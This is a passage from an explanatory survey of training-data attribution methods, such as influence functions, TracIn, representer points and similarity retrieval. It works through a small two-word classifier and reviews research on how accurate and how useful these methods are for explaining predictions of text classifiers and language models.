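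Review B opposes the negative prediction for "great but dull", even though B is itself a negative review containing "dull". The weight of "dull" is −1.4, which overshoots B's label of −1, so a second copy of B would pull that weight back up and make the prediction less negative. Most people would expect B to support the prediction, and someone who saw it tagged "opposing" without an explanation would probably be baffled.

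Overshooting comes from using squared error. Logistic regression, which is more common for classification, has a loss that keeps falling as the score moves further in the right direction. Even with this loss, a training example can oppose a prediction for another example with the same label. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and found that some training images of a 7 lowered the predicted probability that another 7 was a 7. When they left the Hessian out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help.

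How good are the estimates? The model is small enough to check them all by retraining.

| Review removed | Estimated change in score | Actual change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.4 |
| B | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.6 |
| C | +0.24 | +0.60 | 0.6 |

The signs and the order are right, but the sizes are too small, by a factor of 2.5 for B and C. The last column explains why. A review's leverage is how much its own score would rise if its label rose by 1, so C's label accounts for a large part of C's fit. The formula uses a Hessian that still includes C's resistance. In reality, that resistance disappears along with C, and the weights move further. For least squares the correction is exact:

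actual change = estimated change ÷ (1 − leverage)

For C this gives 0.24 ÷ 0.4 = 0.60. Leverages in such a model add up to the number of weights, which is 2 here, so the average over four reviews is 0.5. With 10,000 reviews, the average would be 0.0002, so the correction would hardly matter for a typical review.

The leverage correction could still matter a lot for an unusual training review. Suppose "turgid" occurs in only one training review. Least squares can choose the word's weight to fit that review perfectly, so the review's error and its estimated influence on every prediction are both zero. Yet the model learned everything it knows about "turgid" from that review. The review's leverage is 1, so the correction formula breaks down. This case is plausible because rare words are common in text.

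### What influence can find in simple models

On larger models without such extreme cases, the estimates can be very accurate. Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn, retrained the model, and found that the change in loss closely matched the estimate.

Koh and Liang also used influence to trace a model's errors to its training data. The model, again a logistic regression, predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using data on about 20,000 patients with 127 features each. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who hadn't, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children it hadn't seen. The weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 other features had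 larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. The influence scores for one misclassified child did, because the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples.

Koh and Liang used influence to find wrong labels in a text dataset. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails for training a spam filter, then simulated a person who checks emails one by one and corrects any wrong label. Starting with the emails that had the most influence on their own loss repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails or checking in random order. Both demonstrations concern a developer's search for bad data. Neither involved real participants or tested whether a person who reads the influential examples can predict the model's output or spot its errors.

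### Why neural networks are harder

The derivation assumes that the valley has one lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Their loss is non-convex, which means the landscape has many valleys, some with long flat floors where different parameters fit the data equally well. The curvature along a flat floor is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also often stop training early, to save money or to keep the network from memorizing its data. This leaves the parameters on a slope, where the slopes of the training examples don't cancel. The ground may also curve downwards in some directions, and there the formula would move the parameters the wrong way.

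The size of the Hessian is a separate problem. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

The usual remedy for a loss that is flat or curves downward in some directions is damping, which adds a number λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse without damping is 1,000, so even a tiny gradient moves the parameters a long way. With λ = 0.01, the inverse is about 91. Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters near their current values. For the usual losses, it never has negative curvature, so any positive λ makes it invertible.

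LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) deals with the size by never writing the Hessian down. Multiplying the Hessian by a list of numbers v takes about as much work as computing a gradient, and LiSSA gets from such products to H⁻¹v by repeating one step:

new r = v + old r − H × old r

With one parameter, v = 1 and H = 0.5, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the correct value, 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Each step can estimate the Hessian from a single random training example. In the digit experiment, Koh and Liang got accurate estimates from ten repeats of 5,000 steps, which together used fewer draws than there were images. They needed only one such calculation for each prediction they explained, because H⁻¹∇f is the same for every training example. Once LiSSA has found it, each example takes one more gradient and a multiplication.

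Kronecker-factored approximations (K-FAC) simplify the Hessian instead. K-FAC ignores the interaction between layers and treats the signals entering a layer as statistically independent of the error signals coming back to it. Each layer's curvature can then be stored in two small tables instead of one large one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two tables of a million entries each replace one of a trillion. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error with one more pass over the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and reported that EK-FAC's estimates are about as accurate as LiSSA's and much faster to compute. Even so, the calculation covered only some of each model's layers, and the search for influential texts covered only a fraction of the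 training data.

### The dispute over accuracy

Koh and Liang tested their method on one neural network, with 2,616 parameters. It hadn't fully converged, so they used damping with λ = 0.01. Estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. This was encouraging, but the network was tiny by modern standards.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far that result extends. They first used a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, these drops did not come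 from LiSSA or any other approximation of its inverse.

They then moved to image classifiers. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, left out each in turn and trained for a further 6% of the original steps. The table gives the rank correlations for four of the networks, all with weight decay, from shallowest to deepest. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

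| Network | Digits, worst-predicted image | Digits, typical image | CIFAR-10, worst-predicted image | CIFAR-10, typical image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The quality of the estimates varies as much with the choice of test image as with the network, and someone reading the explanation of a single prediction cannot tell whether it is a good one.

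On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But retraining was a doubtful standard here. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all the data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68, and the effect of leaving out one image in 1.2 million can't be expected to be detectable among changes of that size.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, made that doubt the centre of their reply. They split the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

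- **Warm-start gap:** Retraining from scratch may end in a different valley, while the formula describes the neighbourhood of the current one.
- **Proximity gap:** Damping holds the parameters near their current values, and retraining doesn't.
- **Non-convergence gap:** If training stopped early, retraining also changes the model simply by training it for longer.
- **Linearization error:** The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to a complete removal.
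- **Solver error:** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the inverse.

In the two-word classifier, the entire difference between 0.24 and 0.60 is linearization error, because the model's loss has a single minimum, its training has converged, and the calculation used the exact inverse without damping. In neural networks, by contrast, Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch, including in a small language model.

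They concluded that influence functions estimate something other than leave-one-out retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it directly, one continues from the trained network and raises its loss on one example, while penalizing any change in its predictions on the training data and any movement of its parameters. They compared the influence estimates with retraining and with the PBRF by deleting 20 random training images, one at a time, from networks trained on digits. These are the ordinary (Pearson) correlations:

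| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions agreed closely with the PBRF, but the rank correlations, which matter more for choosing examples to show, were less uniform, at 0.99 for two of the networks and only 0.52 for LeNet. The very low figures for retraining probably overstate the problem a little, because they come from removing random images, whose tiny effects training noise can easily swamp. Basu and colleagues instead removed the images with the highest scores. They also found that retraining from scratch and from the trained parameters gave similar results, whereas Bae and colleagues found that they didn't. Six months after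 the reply, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still described the reason for the fragility as unclear.

If Bae and colleagues are right, the influence calculation is still useful for neural networks, but it supports a different kind of explanation. An influence score is poor evidence that the prediction would have been different, or less certain, if a review had never been in the training data, which is the natural reading of "this review influenced the prediction". It is much better evidence of how the finished model would respond if someone made it partly unlearn the review while keeping its other predictions in place.

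Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, consider it well suited to explanation too, since an explanation of a prediction only makes sense while the model continues to make that prediction. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to describe the finished model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would have happened with different data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* also acknowledges that close agreement with the PBRF does not show how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training that people care about.

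### A controlled test of what the "influential" examples contain

All of these comparisons check one number against another. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested something closer to what a reader of an explanation wants, namely whether the high-scoring examples have the property that produced the output. Their models were language models, which predict the next word instead of assigning a category. They used two sizes of the GPT-2 design and trained them on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The test works like this:

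1. Pick a property, such as the use of words like "anymore". English allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".
2. Find the training sentences that have the property, and train one model with them and another without them.
3. Keep the test sentences for which the full model prefers the correct version and the other model doesn't. The full model must have learned these from the sentences that the other model never saw.
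4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on those test sentences, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

At the largest size, leaving out the sentences cut accuracy for words like "anymore" from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The ranking covered about five million sampled sentences and used the difference between each sentence's influence on the correct version and on the incorrect one.

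Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar two gradients are. In the two-word classifier, dropping the Hessian would give 0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and 0.2, which preserves the signs and the order. On a large model, dropping it discards a lot of information. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the gradients vary across sentences. K-FAC uses the two small tables per layer described above. The next table shows the best results on the largest training set, for grammar and for facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland".

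| Property | Share of the top ten that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "herself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed texts | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, did worse than the best influence method in most cases. But it matched that method on word order in questions, and every sentence it returned for "himself" and "herself" had the property.

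The sentences without the property were often still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn the agreement. The results for facts were messier. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten examples mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short sentence.

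An ordinary user would also have no incorrect version of the sentence to compare with the correct one. Ranking by influence on the correct version alone worked about as well as using both for "there are few", word order and facts, but not for "anymore" or "himself". Lacking the incorrect version may be less of a problem for a two-class text classifier, because raising one label's probability lowers the other's. The study used one architecture and one training run per setting, so the percentages could well differ with other architectures or training runs.

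A sentence that lacks the chosen property may still have shaped the model, and the only way to find out is to retrain without it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15 points of grammar, using small language models and influence scores from EK-FAC. For each point, the researchers set aside the sentences that directly showed it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training data. On every point and in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences that BM25 had picked for their shared vocabulary did less damage, so the influence scores found something that word overlap missed.

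This is good evidence that influence scores can pick out training data that matters, even though Dai and colleagues interpret the scores as estimates of the PBRF, not as predictions of what retraining would do. But the evidence concerns 60,000 sentences taken together, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* also found influence spread over many texts. An explanation can show perhaps five examples, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that those at the very top of the list tend to be outliers that rank highly for many inputs.

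## Which training examples to show a reader

Influence scores are slow to compute, and outliers often fill the top of the ranking, so researchers have looked for faster ways to rank the training data and better ways to choose the few texts a person will read.

### Similarity retrieval

The simplest alternative is similarity retrieval, which can compare words, as BM25 does, or internal representations. A text's internal representation, h, is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compare an input x with a training text z in three ways:

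Euclidean: −|h(x) − h(z)|²

dot product: h(x) · h(z)

cosine: h(x) · h(z) / (|h(x)| × |h(z)|)

In the two-word classifier, the representation is just the two inputs, so the new review "great but dull" is (1, 1). Its cosine similarity is 1 with review C and 0.71 with each of A, B and D. The other two measures also rank C first, with A, B and D tied.

Similarity doesn't distinguish examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it, so a reader will probably think B supports the prediction when it actually opposes it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say there is no guarantee that similarity reflects influence. But similarity is fast to compute and easy to explain, and participants in the hotel-review experiment described later saw similar reviews.

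### TracIn: adding up the training steps

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the model through training. Each training step on an example z moves the parameters a little way down the slope of z's loss. If η is the step size, the loss on the input x falls by approximately

η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(x)

The product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, so that learning from z also helps with x. Adding up the exact changes over every step would account for the whole fall in x's loss during training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that this ideal version assumes training on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. It would also require replaying the whole of training. The practical version uses a few checkpoints,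 which are copies of the parameters saved along the way:

TracIn score = sum over checkpoints i of ηᵢ × ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(x, θᵢ)

TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. If the training data contain many copies of a text, removing one changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives each copy a tiny score. TracIn instead scores each copy by the effect of the training steps taken on it.

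The table shows how much each review changes the two-word classifier's score for "great but dull" per unit of step size. A review with a negative number supports the negative prediction. The first checkpoint is at the start of training, when both weights are zero.

| Review | Text | Cosine similarity | Gradient product, start | Gradient product, end | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "great" | 0.71 | +1 | +0.2 | +0.04 |
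| B | "dull" | 0.71 | −1 | +0.4 | +0.16 |
| C | "great but dull" | 1 | −2 | −0.8 | −0.24 |
| D | "great" | 0.71 | +1 | +0.2 | +0.04 |

At the start of training, B's gradient product has the opposite sign to its influence score. B supports the prediction until the weight of "dull" falls below −1, B's label, and then opposes it. Adding the two checkpoints with equal weight gives −0.6, so B counts as a supporting example. Both answers are reasonable, since B helped teach the model that "dull" is negative before the weight overshot. But whether a reader sees B marked as supporting or opposing depends on which checkpoints somebody saved. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from the period when the loss is falling steadily, and warn that using only the final model could give noisy results.

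"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests TracIn on a classifier that sorts Wikipedia summaries into 14 categories. The classifier correctly labelled Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, as an office holder. The three training examples that most strongly opposed this prediction described a Polish poet and an American pop singer who were also politicians, and an Irish musician whose father was one. All three were labelled "artist". A reader can see at once why texts that mention politicians but carry that label would make "office holder" a less likely prediction for Azaña.

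### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split the model's score itself into contributions from the training examples. Their method requires a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights, and training that has levelled off. At that point, the pull of the penalty on those weights exactly balances the pull of the training examples. The weights must therefore be a weighted sum of the training representations, and so the score for x is

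score(x) = sum over training examples z of α(z) × h(z) · h(x)

α(z) = −(slope of z's loss as its own score changes) / (2λn)

Each term is the representer value of z. It is large if z resembles x and the loss on z is still sensitive to the model's output for z. Apart from the constant factor 2λn, it equals the last-layer gradient product at the end of training. The theorem also guarantees that the terms sum to the score. The two-word classifier has no penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

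Most existing networks don't meet the condition exactly either. Yeh and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the network's outputs. On a set of small photographs, the retraining took 7 seconds and each explanation then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds per image for influence functions. The retrained model matched the original's outputs almost perfectly in this test, but Garima and colleagues object that the explanation then describes a slightly different model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the method also ignores how training examples shaped the earlier layers.

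### Why outliers rise to the top

Before taking the three artists from TracIn's ranking, Garima and colleagues removed every training text that the classifier got wrong, because those texts appeared as strong supporting or opposing examples for many different inputs.

Ranking training texts by gradient product tends to favour texts the classifier gets wrong, because in the last layer the product is a text's similarity to the input multiplied by the text's error. Suppose the classifier gives a correctly labelled text a 99% probability of its label and a mislabelled text a 1% probability of its label. Their errors are 0.01 and 0.99, so the mislabelled text will rank higher unless the other is at least 99 times as similar to the input. Influence functions can make this worse, because the inverse Hessian amplifies gradients in directions that few other training examples constrain, and unusual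 texts tend to have such gradients.

Retrieving mislabelled examples is useful to a developer looking for bad data. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of a set of training photographs wrong labels, then used TracIn to rank all the photographs by how much training on each one affected the model's loss on that same photograph. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. But someone asking why one email went to the spam folder learns little from a mislabelled email that would have been retrieved for any other message too.

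*RelatIF* (2020) corrects for this by comparing an example's influence on the input with its influence in general. In the form that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested, the score is

∇L(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z) / [√(∇L(x) · H⁻¹∇L(x)) × √(∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇L(z))]

Doubling z's error doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the size of the error cancels and only its sign remains. In the two-word classifier, the relative influences on the score are +0.41 for A and D, +0.67 for B and −1 for C. B's influence was four times A's, but its relative influence is only 1.6 times A's. *RelatIF* reports that examples chosen this way are more specific to the input and seem more intuitive, but it leaves testing whether they help people to a future user study.

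### How much does the method matter?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared all these approaches except TracIn's sum over several checkpoints. They used BERT classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences and whether one sentence follows from another. For 50 test texts, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how far the probability of its original prediction fell. The gradient methods in this test used only the last layer.

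| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Similarity, Euclidean | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Similarity, cosine | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Similarity, dot product | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Influence functions | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
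| Relative influence | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Gradient product | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Representer points | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

With 500 examples removed, every method found training data that mattered. Similarity was competitive on sentiment but behind influence functions on sentence pairs. Removing 50 examples, which is closer to the number a person might read, had small effects. At that size, influence functions did no better than random choice on sentence pairs, while similarity did a little better. The random results varied by about 0.02, so many of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

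The gradient and similarity methods reached these results with different sets of texts. Leaving out the Hessian hardly changed the gradient rankings, but similarity rankings correlated only modestly with them. Quite different sets of examples can evidently support the same prediction, so a reader shouldn't take any one set as the only reason for it.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for a known artifact. Sentence-pair classifiers often predict that one sentence follows from another just because the two share many words. For 1,000 inputs designed to expose this error, they measured the word overlap within the retrieved training pairs. Overlap in the ten top-ranked pairs averaged 0.57 with Euclidean similarity and 0.56 with cosine similarity or relative influence, but only 0.44 with influence functions, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. Similarity did no better than random when it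 was computed from a general-purpose sentence model's representations instead of the classifier's own.

In the last layer of a two-class model, dividing out the size of the gradients leaves cosine similarity with a plus or minus sign, which explains why the gradient cosine scored 0.56, the same as cosine similarity. The normalized methods may therefore work better largely because they are closer to similarity retrieval.

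Influence functions over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per test text, or six days for the 1,821 sentences in the sentiment test set. Similarity took about 0.2 seconds for all of them. Using only the last layer cut the influence calculation to under 0.01 seconds per text, and the resulting ranking correlated highly with the five-layer ranking. Similarity is a sensible default for someone who wants a few relevant training texts, but it doesn't distinguish supporting examples from opposing ones.

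### Choosing a set

Ranking examples one by one also produces repetition. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues) gives the example of a text message that promises a "secret admirer". The four most influential training messages are almost identical to it and to one another, so the reader learns only that similar messages were labeled "spam".

AIDE sorts the influential examples into four groups, according to whether they support the prediction and whether they have the predicted label. It picks a few examples from each group, balancing influence, closeness to the input and variety. In the text-message example, the reader also sees "i have a date on sunday with will", a normal message that helps show where the classifier's decision boundary lies.

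For the two-word classifier, this scheme puts C in the "support" group, A and D in "oppose", and B in "oppose by contrast", because B has the predicted label but pushes against the prediction. This is clearer than a single "opposing" tag. However, AIDE's explanation for the last group is that the input doesn't look like these examples. That is plausible but not faithful, since B opposes the prediction because the weight of "dull" overshot.

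Nematov and colleagues tested whether AIDE finds the right examples by planting labelling rules in a spam dataset. One rule was that French messages are spam. They added 110 French messages, labelled 88 as spam and left 22 as exceptions. A good explanation of a French message should show examples that follow the rule as support and exceptions as opposition. The table gives the share of displayed examples that fit this pattern, with the range over three rules.

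| Method | Rule-following examples | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.88–0.99 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Influence functions | 0.52–0.93 | 0.74–0.91 |
| RelatIF | 0.22–0.59 | 0.10–0.25 |
| TracIn | 0.22–0.37 | 0.30–0.38 |

RelatIF did badly because it gives less weight to high-loss examples, and the exceptions had high losses. An unusual training text is sometimes what the reader needs, especially if the input is unusual in the same way. AIDE keeps such texts if they are close to the input. But Nematov and colleagues didn't compare these methods with plain similarity retrieval, which might also have found the French messages.

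AIDE changes its display depending on whether the prediction is correct, wrong or ambiguous. This suits a developer who knows the correct label. Someone using the explanation to decide whether to trust the prediction doesn't yet know if it is correct, so they can't choose the right display.

The user study doesn't show whether AIDE helps with that. Its 33 volunteers rated AIDE's explanations for a classifier of dog and fish photographs, but they saw no explanations from other methods and didn't have to predict the classifier's output. Between 67% and 88% agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction, depending on the type of prediction and their knowledge of machine learning.

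### Are the top ten worse than random?

Schoenegger and Roth (January 2026) propose a way to score a set of examples without retraining. They take the gradient of the test input and try to rebuild it as a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score is

10 × log₁₀(squared size of the test gradient / squared error of the reconstruction)

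and its unit is the decibel (dB). A score of 0 dB is no better than guessing a gradient of zero, and every 10 dB means a tenfold change in the squared error.

They used three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, and explained 1,000 test inputs with examples from a pool of 86,600. These are the average scores for sets of ten:

| Selection | Score |
|---|---|
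| Highest influence, two estimators | −22.9 and −22.3 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB |
| Lowest influence | −0.1 dB |
| BM25 | +22.2 dB |
| BM25, adjusted for variety | +30.0 dB |

On this measure, the most influential examples were much less relevant than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth's own selection method, which picks a varied set from the 100 most influential examples, improved the influence-based scores by only a few decibels.

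The result is striking, but the scoring rule probably exaggerates it. Because the weights must add up to 1, they can't shrink a large gradient. A single example whose gradient points in the right direction but is ten times too long would score −19 dB. An irrelevant example with almost no gradient would score about 0 dB, which is suspiciously close to what the least influential examples got. Schoenegger and Roth instead argue that the least influential examples score well because removing them would disturb the prediction least. The most influential examples may score low largely because of the outlier problem again, since outliers have large gradients. BM25 also does surprisingly well, and its error below 1% suggests that the training data contained near copies of many test inputs.

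To check the relevance score, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and measured whether its original output became more probable. The correlation between the score and the change in probability was only 0.09 over all selections but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 dB, so the score seems informative mainly for sets that are already good. They didn't test classifiers or human readers, and they say relevance is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't guarantee one.

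### What practitioners asked for

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who used or built machine-learning systems in fields such as health care and recruitment. None of them knew about explanations based on training examples, so they responded to a description of the idea.

The developers mentioned mislabelled examples, outliers, and examples near to or far from the boundary between classes. Most of them spent much of their time cleaning data, so they may want to see the outliers that RelatIF hides. One doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative. A doctor who used a prediction model wanted to see similar cases to help judge how far to trust the model. However, the doctor had very little time to look at them and called back-and-forth interaction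 with the system "absolutely unrealistic".

The follow-up, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 31 model developers. The developers used a mock debugging tool to investigate a misclassified bird photograph and a credit-scoring error. The tool ranked training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight. Participants could choose among these rankings and view one to ten examples.

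Developers chose to see ten training examples, the maximum, in 64% of cases, and nobody chose just one. They said a group gave them a better overview and let them check their guess about the cause of the error, although some wanted the group small enough to manage. They had no significant preference among the rankings. They chose to remove examples, the change that influence functions usually estimate, in 38% of cases, and to give examples extra weight in 39%. The choice often depended on what the developer already suspected. For example, someone who thought the training data lacked variety wanted to add more data, and a list of harmful examples to delete would not have helped much.

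## One BERT model explained both ways

A developer can explain the same prediction with highlighted words and with influential training examples, but the two explanations may not be consistent. In 2020, Han and colleagues tested this on BERT, in what they believed was the first such comparison in natural language processing. They suspected that highlights would work well for judging sentiment and badly for tasks that involve reasoning, so they trained one classifier for each type of task.

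The sentiment classifier learned from 10,000 film-review sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) and reached 89.6% accuracy. Han and colleagues explained its predictions for 50 other sentences. They computed the word highlights using gradient times input and the influence scores using LiSSA with damping. Both methods explained the model's predicted label, even when it was wrong.

### A task where single words reveal little

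Han and colleagues used natural language inference as their reasoning task. The classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They merged the last two labels into "not entailed". They trained the classifier on 10,000 of the 393,000 pairs in MNLI, a collection from ten genres of text, and it reached 84.6% accuracy.

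One of Han and colleagues' test pairs had the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The premise entails the hypothesis, but it no longer does if "manager" and "secretary" trade places in the premise, even though the pair still contains the same words. In a film review, "dull" is evidence for a negative label almost wherever it appears, but no word in the manager pair favours either label by itself, because the answer depends on how the words relate to one another. Han and colleagues argue that a method that scores words separately can't explain such a prediction.

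The test pairs came from HANS, a dataset built to catch classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Every word of a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. A classifier that answers "entailed" whenever the two sentences share many words will therefore be wrong about half the time. Han and colleagues explained 30 pairs, one for each of the dataset's sentence types.

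### Retraining without the influential tenth

Influence functions aren't guaranteed to be accurate for a network like BERT, so Han and colleagues first tested the scores by retraining the model. For each test input, they removed a tenth of the training data, retrained from five random starting points, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment, change in points | Inference, change in points |
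|---|---|---|
| Most supporting 10% | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposing 10% | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| 10% with scores nearest zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random 10% | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The supporting examples clearly mattered more than random ones. The evidence for the opposing examples is weaker because the rise on sentiment was smaller than its margin of error (0.50 points).

A tenth of the training data is 1,000 examples, far more than anyone would read. In the comparison of retrieval methods described earlier, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed only the 50 most influential sentence pairs, which had no more effect than removing random ones. The random control may also make the influence scores look slightly better than they are. Supporting examples probably tend to have the predicted label, so removing 1,000 of them also makes that label rarer. Removing random examples with the same label would have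 been a fairer comparison.

The influence scores were also slow to compute. One test input took about ten minutes on a single graphics card (an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti), even with only 10,000 training examples and two-thirds of BERT's layers frozen. One of the experiments below needed four sets of scores for each of the 80 inputs, or roughly 53 hours at that rate, which helps explain why the samples are so small.

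### Do the highlights and the examples agree?

Highlights score words and influence functions score training examples, so the two can't be compared directly. For each input, Han and colleagues picked the word that counted most for the prediction, the word that counted most against it, and the word with the median score. They then looked for training examples that contained one of these words and had the predicted label. If the two explanations agree, examples containing the word that counted most for the prediction should have the highest influence scores. They generally did on the sentiment task, but the pattern was reversed on the inference task.

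In the other experiment, they deleted one of the three words from the input and recalculated the influence scores. The table shows how much of the original top 0.1% (ten examples) remained. Deleting the word that mattered most to the prediction should change the list most.

| Deleted word | Sentiment, top ten unchanged | Inference, top ten unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Counted most for the prediction | 65.2% | 46.0% |
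| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Counted most against the prediction | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The sentiment results again matched the expectation. On natural language inference, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list of retrieved training examples most. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods are consistent on sentiment but could "tell very different stories" on inference.

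The disagreement on inference is narrower than that suggests. Deleting either of the two extreme words replaced more than half of the top ten examples, whereas deleting the median word replaced about a fifth. The highlights therefore identified words that mattered to the influence ranking, and by this measure they separated important words from unimportant ones more sharply than on sentiment. The two methods disagreed on the direction of each word's effect. This may be partly because deleting a word can break the sentence. Without "by", the premise becomes "The manager was encouraged the secretary", which could disturb the model whichever label "by" had favoured.

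*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) uses the term "agreement as evaluation" for judging explanations by whether they match, and traces the practice to Jain and Wallace, who compared attention weights with simpler word scores. But neither explanation is known to be correct, and Han and colleagues computed both from gradients of the same model, so an error could affect both. Agreement may also be easy to get on sentiment, since a method that just searched the training data for the highlighted word would pass the first experiment without using the model.

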